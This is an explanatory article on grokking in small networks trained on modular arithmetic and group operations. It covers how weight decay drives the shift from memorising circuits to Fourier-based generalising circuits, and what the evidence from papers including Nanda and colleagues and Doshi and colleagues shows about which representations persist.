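# Grokking and the cleanup phase in neural network training: which internal representations persist

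## What is grokking, and what does weight decay do during training?

Grokking occurs when a neural network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples early but answers unseen examples correctly only much later. In between, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of training steps, the network does little better than guess on unseen examples. Training accuracy is already perfect by the time the network improves, so it does not reflect the improvement. The network's internal workings are what change, and small networks that grok have become a standard case for studying which of those workings survive further training.

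### Learning clock arithmetic

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Much of the work on grokking trains networks on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face, which has modulus 12, five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With modulus 97, a common choice in experiments, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums, so an experimenter can list them all, pick some at random as the training set and keep the rest as the test set (many papers call it the "validation set"). The experimenter uses only the training set to adjust the weights, and uses the test set to check whether the network has learned the rule or only memorized the training sums.

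The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 61 comes after 60. The first layer of weights maps each symbol to a list of numbers, called its embedding, which starts out random and changes during training. Later layers combine the embeddings of the two inputs and produce 97 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

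The loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers. Most of these experiments use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a loss of about 4.6. The loss falls close to zero when the network gives the correct answer a probability near 1, and it can rise far above 4.6 when nearly all the probability goes to a wrong answer. Each training step computes the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with a small change in each weight, and then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the training set.

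### The delay

Power, Burda and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Grokking* (2022); Power and colleagues had presented an earlier version at a workshop in 2021. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network that underlies current language models, on tables for a range of operations. The network had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97, using half of the table as the training set. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and approached the same level only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, a sign that the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers. They trained this network without weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin,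 but used weight decay in most of their other runs.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. For a harder task, combining reorderings of five objects, Power and colleagues measured the median number of steps to 99% test accuracy. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point less data increased that number by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase over five points. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, so the gap widens because generalisation slows down. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together, so there was little grokking. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

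### Why a perfect fit leaves the mechanism open

The network has about 400,000 weights, and the training set, half of the division table, has fewer than 5,000 examples, so a very large number of weight settings fit the training set perfectly. Power and colleagues tested this capacity by replacing the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones drawn at random from other equations. The network still reached 100% training accuracy in about the same time. A network that can memorize thousands of arbitrary answers can also memorize the correct ones without using arithmetic.

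*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines the set of perfect fits as {θ : L(θ) = 0}, where θ is all the weights and L is the training loss. This is an idealisation for cross-entropy, since that loss only approaches zero. Some members of the set are lookup tables and others compute the sum. Both fit the training examples equally well, so the training loss does not favour either kind.

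*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a toy network trained on ordinary addition. The network adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, which outputs the answer. Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If the embeddings are equally spaced along a line, the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8. The decoder has already learned to output 14 at that point, so it gets 5 + 9 right too. If the embeddings are scattered at random, the decoder can still learn 14 for 6 + 8, but the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to a point it wasn't trained on. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the training set forces the equal spacing only if it includes enough pairs. For the numbers 0 to 9, they put the threshold at roughly 40% of all pairs, and their trained networks changed behaviour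 at about the same share.

The arrangement of the embeddings is an example of a representation, the way a network's weights and activations encode information about the input. (Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input.) A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one algorithm. A memorising circuit gives correct answers only on the training examples, whereas a generalising circuit computes the underlying rule and so also works on unseen examples. One network can contain both at once, as Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in a small transformer in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its training passed through memorisation, the gradual formation of a generalising circuit, and a cleanup phase in which the memorising circuit disappeared.

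Strad, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from grokking in general that a model's outputs alone don't reliably show how it reasons. This matters to people concerned with learned goals, meaning internal representations of an outcome that steer a model's behaviour across situations. If training can replace one mechanism with another while the answers on the training data stay perfect, it might also simplify, remove or preserve a goal without any visible sign.

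### Weight decay

Since the training loss does not choose among the perfect fits, any other influence on the weights, even a weak one, can matter a great deal. In most grokking experiments that influence is weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. The usual training procedure is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. In the form now in common use, its update for a single weight is

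w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·g

Here w is the weight, η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of weight decay. The gradient step g is a running average of recent gradients, divided by a running measure of their typical size. Each update shrinks the weight by the fraction ηλ, then moves it in the direction that lowers the training loss.

An older method adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. The two methods are equivalent with plain gradient descent, but Loshchilov and Hutter showed that they differ with Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. Adam divides the penalty along with the rest of the gradient, so the penalty has little effect on weights with large gradients. AdamW keeps the shrinking separate and applies it to all weights at the same rate. The original AdamW paper used the factor 1 − λ, without the learning rate, while *AdamW* in PyTorch,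 a widely used programming library, uses 1 − ηλ.

Power and colleagues set η to 0.001 and λ to 1 in most of their runs, as did Nanda and colleagues in their main run. With these settings, weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. The decay timescale is 1/(ηλ) = 1,000 steps, the time in which a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to about 37% of its size. After 5,000 steps, it is below 1%. This decay is strong compared with PyTorch's default of λ = 0.01, which has a timescale of 100,000 steps at the same learning rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for training language models.

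A weight that the network needs does not fade away like this. As it shrinks, the training loss rises, and the gradient pushes it back up. What disappears is whatever contributes little to the loss. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, show the process on a task so simple that the right solution is known in advance. The network sees thirty random binary digits and has to say whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s; the other 27 are a distraction. Trained on a fixed set of 1,200 sequences, it first memorised them with large weights on all thirty digits. Later the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits dwindled to almost nothing, and test accuracy shot up as the last of them went. The training loss rose slightly beforehand: the network was giving up a little accuracy of fit in return for smaller weights. (For this task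 they used a variant of weight decay that pulls on all weights with equal force, whatever their size.)

Weight decay favours settings with a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) among those that fit the data about equally well. The update doesn't use the test set. Weight decay therefore helps generalisation only where the rule can be implemented with a smaller norm than the lookup table. Later work describes this comparison in terms of circuit efficiency. A smaller norm doesn't account for the whole benefit, because Power and colleagues found that pulling the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though not quite as much.

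### When grokking appears

Grokking is one of four outcomes that Liu and colleagues distinguished when they varied the learning rate and weight decay. Definitions differ slightly between papers. The table gives the cut-offs in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026).

| Outcome | Final training accuracy | Final test accuracy | Test accuracy when training accuracy reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
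| Comprehension | 95% or more | 95% or more | 50% or more |
| Grokking | 95% or more | 95% or more | below 50% |
| Memorisation | 95% or more | below 95% | not applicable |
| Confusion | below 95% | below 95% | not applicable |

Pearce and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks on the binary-digit task with different settings and saw all four outcomes. With too little weight decay, the network kept its memorised answers. With more, it grokked, and with still more, it learned the general solution without the delay. With too much, it learned nothing. This last outcome follows from the update rule. AdamW's rescaling keeps g at around 1 or less, so shrinking and growth balance when a weight is at most about 1/λ in size. If λ is very large, no weight can grow large enough to be useful. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes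 a study in which excessive decay likewise kept the network from forming the representation the task requires.

The boundaries are harder to locate. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), nearly all configurations grokked at a weight decay of λ = 1 or above and fewer than 60% did at 0.1, while the delay before grokking fell more than tenfold between 0.1 and 3. The paper conjectures a critical value near 1, below which the memorised solution is stable. That seems too strong, since a fair number of runs at 0.1 still grokked. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that a network learning two tasks grokked after roughly 98,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and after 28,000 to 45,000 steps at 0.2 to 0.3. An experimenter who stopped at step 50,000 would have classified the weaker setting as memorisation.

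The same caution applies to runs with no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking at λ = 0 unless they added another regulariser, such as dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. But their standard run lasted 40,000 steps, and Power and colleagues' division network, also trained without weight decay, needed close to a million steps to grok.

The right amount of decay also varies with the size of the problem. When trained on 30% of the table with λ = 1, the networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked for modulus 113 but never generalised for modulus 53, where they needed λ = 5. For modulus 401, they generalised at once at every λ tested from 0.3 to 8. Nanda and colleagues guess that a 53 × 53 table is so easy to memorise that only heavy decay makes the rule preferable, while 30% of a 401 × 401 table is so many examples that the rule has the advantage from the start.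 *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* reports a similar trend for powers (x to the power y), with memorisation becoming rarer and finally disappearing as the modulus rose from 97 to 1,997.

Grokking needs a medium-sized training set. For modulus 113, Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation within 40,000 steps when they trained the network on 10 or 20% of the addition table, grokking at 30 to 50%, and immediate generalisation from 60% upwards. They also trained a network to add five-digit numbers. When they used an unlimited supply of new problems, training and test loss fell together, because problems almost never repeated and memorising them would not have reduced the loss. When they restricted the training set to 700 problems, the network memorised them first and grokked later.

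## What does the network compute once it generalises, and when does it learn to?

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that one small transformer had learned by studying its weights, then went back through the training run to find when the algorithm had appeared. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) had posted a first account of the work online as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*.

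The network was trained to add modulo 113, using a random 30% (about 3,830) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It received each sum as three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and gave its answer at the equals sign. Its single layer began with four attention heads, units that carried information from the positions of a and b to the equals sign in proportions that depended on the inputs. The result went to 512 neurons. Each neuron computed a weighted sum and applied ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A final set of weights turned the neurons' outputs into 113 logits.

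Training ran for 40,000 epochs with the AdamW settings given earlier (a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1). Each epoch was a single step that used the whole training set. The network fitted the training set early on, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

### Addition as rotation

The trained network adds numbers much as you add hours on a clock face, by turning a hand further round, but it uses several dials at once. Each dial has a whole-number frequency k, and adding 1 turns its hand by k/113 of a full turn, or w_k = 2πk/113 radians. Adding 113 therefore turns the hand exactly k times and brings it back to where it started, so sums wrap round at 113.

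The network encodes the position of a hand by its cosine and sine, which are its horizontal and vertical coordinates. For a given frequency, write α, β and γ for the angles w_k a, w_k b and w_k c, where c is a possible answer. The computation then has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos α and sin α, and b into cos β and sin β.
2. Attention and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
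   - cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
   - sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β
3. The last set of weights compares the total angle with the angle of every possible answer c:
   - cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

The last of these cosines is cos(w_k(a + b − c)), and the logit for c is a weighted sum of this cosine across the frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens at every frequency when c equals a + b modulo 113, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

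Step 3 needs only additions and fixed multipliers, because cos γ and sin γ are constants that the weights can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies one input by another. Attention can do this multiplication because it scales the information from each position by an amount that depends on the inputs. The neurons can do it because applying ReLU to a sum of two waves gives an output that includes their product.

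For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. On the dial with frequency 14, the number 50 turns the hand 700/113 of a turn, which is six full turns plus 22/113 of another, and leaves it at 70.1°. The number 80 leaves it at 328.1°. The cosines of these angles are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.528. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528, about 0.79, and a sine of about 0.62. These are the coordinates of 38.2°, the position of 17 on this dial.

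A single dial would not clearly separate 17 from other answers, because on one dial 25 lies only 3.2° away and scores 0.998. On the dial with frequency 35, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. The table gives the scores of four possible answers at this network's five frequencies, weighted equally.

| Frequency k | 17 (correct) | 18 | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
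| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The correct answer, 17, scores 5, and its neighbour 18 scores about −1.97. The next highest scores are about 2.59 each, for 1 and 33, which are both sixteen places from 17. The trained network weights the frequencies unequally and scales all the waves up, because wider gaps between the logits lower the loss.

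### Evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues call this algorithm Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. For modulus 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, since k and 113 − k give the same waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable size. The later parts of the network made significant use of only five, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The embeddings started out random, so this regularity came from training.

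For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from waves at a single frequency and their products accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. These neurons fall into groups by frequency. The 44 neurons in the frequency 14 group, for example, affect the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine at that frequency. In effect, the network does the addition five times in parallel, once at each frequency. Two of the attention heads also multiply waves, each at a single frequency. The other two amplify the embedding, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that they compensate for weight decay keeping the embedding small.

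The weights from the neurons to the logits could span up to 113 independent directions, but they lie almost entirely along ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the total norm. Along each of the ten directions, the predicted wave, cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)), explains 93 to 98% of the variation in the neurons' output.

A close match could still describe something the network computes but does not need, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, a procedure called ablation. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. In a separate test on the neurons' outputs, keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. Deleting only those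 ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

These ablations are the strongest evidence that the network uses this algorithm, because they show that it depends on the waves the algorithm predicts and on little else. Removing everything else also lowered the loss, which means the finished network still contained some leftover activity that slightly interfered with its answers.

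### Two measures of hidden progress

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b and defined two new losses, each leaving out some of the waves.

Restricted loss is the loss computed after deleting everything except a constant and the waves of a + b at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with the generalising circuit alone.

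Excluded loss is measured on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. This isolates the memorising circuit, which acts as a lookup table. Such a table isn't tied to particular frequencies, so its contribution should be spread over thousands of waves, and deleting a few should barely affect it. The measure uses only training examples because the memorising circuit gives correct answers only on those.

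Nanda and colleagues also tracked the sum of the squared weights (the squared parameter norm) and the Gini coefficient of the weights' Fourier components. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is low when the components at all frequencies are similar in size and high when a few frequencies dominate.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The measures divide the run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

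| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Stays low | Stays low |
| Test loss | Stays high | Stays high | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls | Falls sharply |
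| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss. Deleting the key frequencies makes no difference, so the network is fitting the training set without them. Restricted loss stays high because the network has no working generalising circuit yet.

Over the next 8,000 epochs, training and test loss barely move, but excluded loss rises, which means that the training answers depend more and more on the key frequencies. The network is gradually changing how it produces the same answers. The sum of squared weights falls over the same period, and Nanda and colleagues take this as a sign that weight decay drives the change. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the generalising circuit never formed.

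This gradual change is evidence against Beren Millidge's suggestion, cited by Nanda and colleagues, that a network which already fits its training set may drift at random among the perfect fits until it reaches one that generalises. Random drift would not explain why the key frequencies strengthen steadily over thousands of epochs before the network generalises.

In the cleanup phase, test loss drops, the sum of squared weights falls sharply and the weights become much more concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues think this happens because the generalising circuit can now handle the task with smaller weights than the memorising circuit, so weight decay removes the memorising circuit. The network can continue to compress after test accuracy levels off.

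*Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a later study of modular addition, objects that these measures describe training only at a high level and don't clearly explain the optimisation. The objection is fair, because restricted and excluded loss show that the network changes from one mechanism to another, but not which forces on the individual weights cause the change. They also don't predict when the jump will happen, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge.

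### Why test accuracy jumps only during cleanup

Both circuits add to the same 113 logits. They agree on training examples, so training accuracy is perfect whatever their relative strengths. On an unseen example, the generalising circuit adds most to the right answer's logit, while the memorising circuit adds arbitrary amounts to all the logits. The network then gives the right answer only if the generalising circuit's contribution outweighs this noise.

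Suppose the sum 50 + 80 is not in the training set, and the generalising circuit gives a logit of 5 to the correct answer, 17, and 2.59 to 33. If the memorising circuit adds 3 to the logit for 33 and nothing to the logit for 17 (numbers invented for illustration), the total for 33 is 5.59 and the network gets the sum wrong. If weight decay shrinks the 3 to 2, the total for 33 falls to 4.59 and the network gets the sum right, although the generalising circuit has not changed. Across thousands of test sums, a steady decline in the noise from the memorising circuit can therefore turn many wrong answers into right ones within a fairly short stretch of training.

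Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation on the saved copies. When they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, accuracy improved during training. The network already had the ability to do the sums, but other activity was masking it.

The generalising circuit continues to strengthen after epoch 9,400, during cleanup, while the memorising circuit weakens. Restricted loss keeps falling over this period, and its curve bends at about the point where test loss starts to drop. Both changes help the network predict the right answer, but the published measures do not separate their effects.

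### Other runs and other operations

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting point. All four used Fourier multiplication, with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies varied with the starting point. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, while another used 40, 44 and 53. Like the main network, these four finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

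Nanda and colleagues also changed the modulus, the number of layers and the size of the training set. They report that every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm, but a weighted sum of the cosines it predicts explained 99% of the variation in one network's logits and only 64% in another's. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay had between five and nine key frequencies, and their embeddings were much less concentrated on them. So weight decay is partly responsible for the main network's tidy structure, although Nanda and colleagues think the dropout networks may also have needed more training.

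Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis from addition to other operations by training networks on finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Modular addition is one example. Another is S₅, the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects. Combining two elements of S₅ means doing one reordering after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

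The general algorithm replaces rotations with matrices, which are square tables of numbers that one can multiply together. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a of a group in such a way that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. They call this assignment a representation. The word has a different meaning in machine learning, so "matrix representation" is clearer here. The network proceeds as follows:

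1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined element.
3. For each possible answer c, the last set of weights computes the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the correct answer, ab. For modular addition, each matrix is a rotation of the plane, and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)). Fourier multiplication is therefore a special case of this algorithm, in which each key frequency corresponds to one matrix representation.

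Chughtai and colleagues studied one S₅ network that had embeddings, one layer of neurons and a final set of weights, but no attention. It used two matrix representations. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 if an even number of swaps produces the reordering and −1 if an odd number does. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Of the 128 neurons, 7 were used for the sign representation, 119 were used for the standard representation and 2 were always off. Deleting the product matrix of the standard representation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 from assigning equal probability to all 120 answers. Deleting the sign raised the loss only to 0.0009.

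This network went through the same three phases, which partly overlapped. It learned the sign around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. The sign is easy to learn but only narrows the possible answers from 120 to 60. In another run, the network learned two representations at different times and grokked in two stages.

They then analysed seven groups, using networks with and without attention and four random starting points for each combination. They conclude that all of these networks used the general algorithm. Deleting the terms it predicts made the loss worse than guessing for every group. Keeping only those terms lowered the average loss in both kinds of network for the three groups made up of reorderings, but raised the loss for modular addition. For transformers with modulus 118, the average rose from below 10⁻⁶ to about 0.26. That is still far better than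 guessing, but the predicted terms don't account for all of those networks' confidence. Perhaps the analysis missed some weaker frequencies.

The networks also differed in which matrix representations they used. Over 50 runs on S₅, networks most often used two, typically the sign and standard representations, but some used more or different ones. They learned the standard representation more often than the closely related "standard-sign" representation, although the latter performs better for the same parameter norm. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the hypothesis that similar training produces similar mechanisms. Their results support the weak version, in which networks share a general method, but count against the strong version, in which they also share particular circuits.

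### How much one analysed network can establish

If the analysis is sound, Nanda and colleagues' network shows that a generalising circuit can develop for thousands of steps without visibly affecting test accuracy, and that gradual internal changes can produce a sudden jump in performance. A single network can't show how common this is, or even that other networks learn modular addition in the same way.

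In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. With ordinary attention, the network used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. When they held the attention constant across inputs, the network still placed the numbers on circles but used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

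The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between a and b on the circle and works out the answer from the direction in which that midpoint lies from the centre. If a and b are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The logits show this weakness. In place of cos(w_k(a + b − c)), they follow

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the network less confident for some values of a − b. The network can still reach 100% accuracy because it uses several circles with different frequencies, and where one gives a weak signal, others give a stronger one.

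A formula can fit a network's logits fairly well even if the network does not use it. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, but the incorrect Clock formula still explained about 75%. Nanda and colleagues' main network passes stricter tests than a fit to the logits, and the ordinary transformer that Zhong and colleagues examined also behaved like a Clock. But the 64% fit in one of the other runs is too weak to identify the algorithm.

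Many successful networks may not use circles. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with different widths and attention strengths. Of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% had clearly circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12%. Their cut-off for a circle was strict, so some of the remaining networks may have had nearly circular embeddings, but others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves.

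*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives a competing account of the group networks. It analyses one-layer networks trained on the reorderings of five and six objects and concludes that they use cosets, which are blocks of elements that share some property, such as all the reorderings that move the first object to third place. Each block known to contain the answer rules out other candidates, until only one is left. Like Chughtai and colleagues, the paper found neurons that specialise in a single matrix representation, but these neurons responded to particular subgroups (smaller groups inside the larger one). The two accounts therefore agree on part of what the network contains but differ on how the network uses it. The paper recommends treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly. That seems right, especially as the disagreement arose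 on a task whose mathematics is completely understood.

There is stronger evidence for the phases than for the details of the algorithm, because the phases recur in different groups and kinds of network. But researchers can only measure restricted and excluded loss if they know which components make up the generalising circuit, and Nanda and colleagues found those by reverse-engineering the trained network by hand. They suggest a version that needs less hindsight, which computes excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and takes the largest value, though it still assumes that the solution consists of waves.

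These experiments also test a narrow kind of generalisation. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which continues the work on S₅, notes that the test set contains only new combinations of elements seen in training. The same is true of modular addition, where the network fills in the missing entries of a table whose rows and columns all appear in the training data. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models solve much harder tasks using many, larger circuits. They consider it unclear whether this kind of analysis will ever explain a significant part of what such models do.

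## How much is removed after the network generalises, and how long does it take?

When every training answer is correct, a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit give the same answers on the whole training set, so it is hard to tell which weights belong to which. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, avoided this problem by training networks on addition tables that contained random wrong answers. A network can reproduce these only by memorising them, so the share it reproduces measures memorisation, while its accuracy on unseen sums measures generalisation.

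### Finding the memorising neurons

Doshi and colleagues mainly used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of plain layers without attention. It had 500 neurons that each squared their input. They trained it on half of the addition table for modulus 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones.

The generalising neurons in such a network have weights that follow a wave, much as in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. To measure how wave-like a neuron was, Doshi and colleagues took the Fourier transform of its weights and computed the inverse participation ratio (IPR), a quantity borrowed from physics:

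IPR = Σ|u_i|⁴ / (Σ|u_i|²)²

Here the u_i are the Fourier components. The IPR is 1 if only one component is present and 1/97 if all 97 are equally large. A neuron's score is the average IPR of its three sets of weights, two for the numbers being added and one for the possible answers.

Without weight decay or other explicit regularisation, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the test set and the training set, including the training sums with wrong answers. Its neurons split into two groups, one with a high inverse participation ratio (IPR) and one with a low IPR. Doshi and colleagues then deleted neurons one at a time. Starting from the lowest IPR steadily reduced accuracy on the corrupted sums, while accuracy on the test set and the correct training sums stayed high. Starting from the highest reduced test accuracy, but the network still reproduced the wrong answers. The network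 therefore used largely separate neurons to memorise the wrong answers and to generalise.

This result also shows that high test accuracy doesn't mean the memorising neurons have been removed. The network generalised almost perfectly with them intact, presumably because the waves outweighed whatever noise those neurons added on unseen sums.

With weight decay at λ = 5, the network memorised only some of the wrong answers, and at λ = 15 it memorised none. At λ = 15, test accuracy was 100%, but training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of correct labels, because the network gave the right answer even to sums that were mislabelled in the training set. Doshi and colleagues report that in such runs the network first reaches high accuracy on both sets, and training accuracy drops later as the network unlearns the corrupted examples.

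This is a harder test of removal than ordinary grokking. When all the labels are correct, losing the memorising circuit barely affects performance once the generalising circuit works. Here, the network stopped reproducing a third of its training labels. But the weight decay was also far stronger. With a learning rate of 0.01, λ = 15 gives a decay timescale of about seven steps, compared with 1,000 in the main run of Nanda and colleagues. At λ = 20, the generalising circuit collapsed too. The experiment shows that weight decay can eliminate memorisation almost completely, but it doesn't show that weight decay does so at the usual strengths.

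### Removing neurons or turning them down

The networks trained with strong weight decay had almost no low-IPR neurons left and correspondingly more high-IPR ones. Dropout had the same effect. Doshi and colleagues conclude that both methods convert memorising neurons into generalising ones. Their histograms compare separately trained networks, so they show that the final population is different but not whether individual neurons switched roles.

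Doshi and colleagues attribute the effect of dropout to duplicated neurons. Waves for modulus 97 have at most 49 distinct frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons can have about ten neurons for each frequency. Switching off one neuron at random therefore does little harm. A memorised answer has no such duplicates, so dropout favours the wave solution.

BatchNorm is a layer that standardises each neuron's output across a batch of examples and then multiplies it by a learned weight. Unlike weight decay, it left the low-IPR neurons in place at the end of training, even in networks that had stopped reproducing wrong answers. It had given them small multipliers and the high-IPR neurons large ones. You therefore can't tell from a network's answers alone whether its memorising neurons have been removed or only scaled down.

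The methods don't differ in quite the same way in other networks. In one-layer transformers and three-layer MLPs, weight decay again shifted the neurons towards high IPR, and it was the only method that made the networks drop the wrong answers entirely. Dropout mostly stopped these networks from learning well, and with BatchNorm they kept both circuits.

### The decay timescale

How long should removal take? After t steps without a gradient, weight decay alone leaves a weight at

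w_t = w_0(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ w_0 e^(−ηλt)

A weight that is decaying freely halves every ln 2/(ηλ) steps. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, where ηλ = 0.001, that is about 693 epochs. Their cleanup phase lasted 4,600 epochs, from 9,400 to 14,000, which is long enough for such a weight to fall to 1% of its size. Its effect on the network's answers would fade faster, because the output depends on products of weights. A signal that passes through two freely decaying weights halves in strength about every 347 epochs.

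Real memorising weights can't have followed this curve throughout, although its match with the length of cleanup is suggestive. The network had memorised the training set by epoch 1,400. If its memorising weights had decayed freely from then on, they would have shrunk to 0.03% of their size by epoch 9,400, but test loss was still high at that point. Gradients must have sustained the memorising circuit for much of those 8,000 epochs.

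In the update rule, weight decay and the gradient step cancel when −g = λw. AdamW rescales the gradient, so even a very small gradient can hold a weight in place if it keeps pointing the same way. The gradient counteracts decay in the lookup table's weights while the table still lowers the training loss a little. This effect fades only as the generalising circuit takes over producing the answers, so how fast the table is removed depends on how fast that happens as well as on ηλ.

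A neuron can contribute to both the memorising and the generalising circuit, and its weights can change from an irregular pattern into a wave without shrinking much. In that case, training removes the memorised content without removing the weights that held it.

### Two theories of the delay

Two papers from 2026 try to calculate the delay before generalisation. Truong and colleagues derive what they call the norm-separation delay law:

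T_grok − T_mem = Θ((1/γ) · log(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²))

T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which the network memorises and generalises, and ‖θ_mem‖ and ‖θ_post‖ are the parameter norms at memorisation and after grokking. The contraction rate γ is ηλ for plain gradient descent and, according to the paper, at least ηλ for AdamW. Θ means that the two sides agree up to a constant factor. The reasoning resembles that for a single weight, where a quantity that shrinks by a fixed fraction per step takes time proportional to the logarithm of the total reduction.

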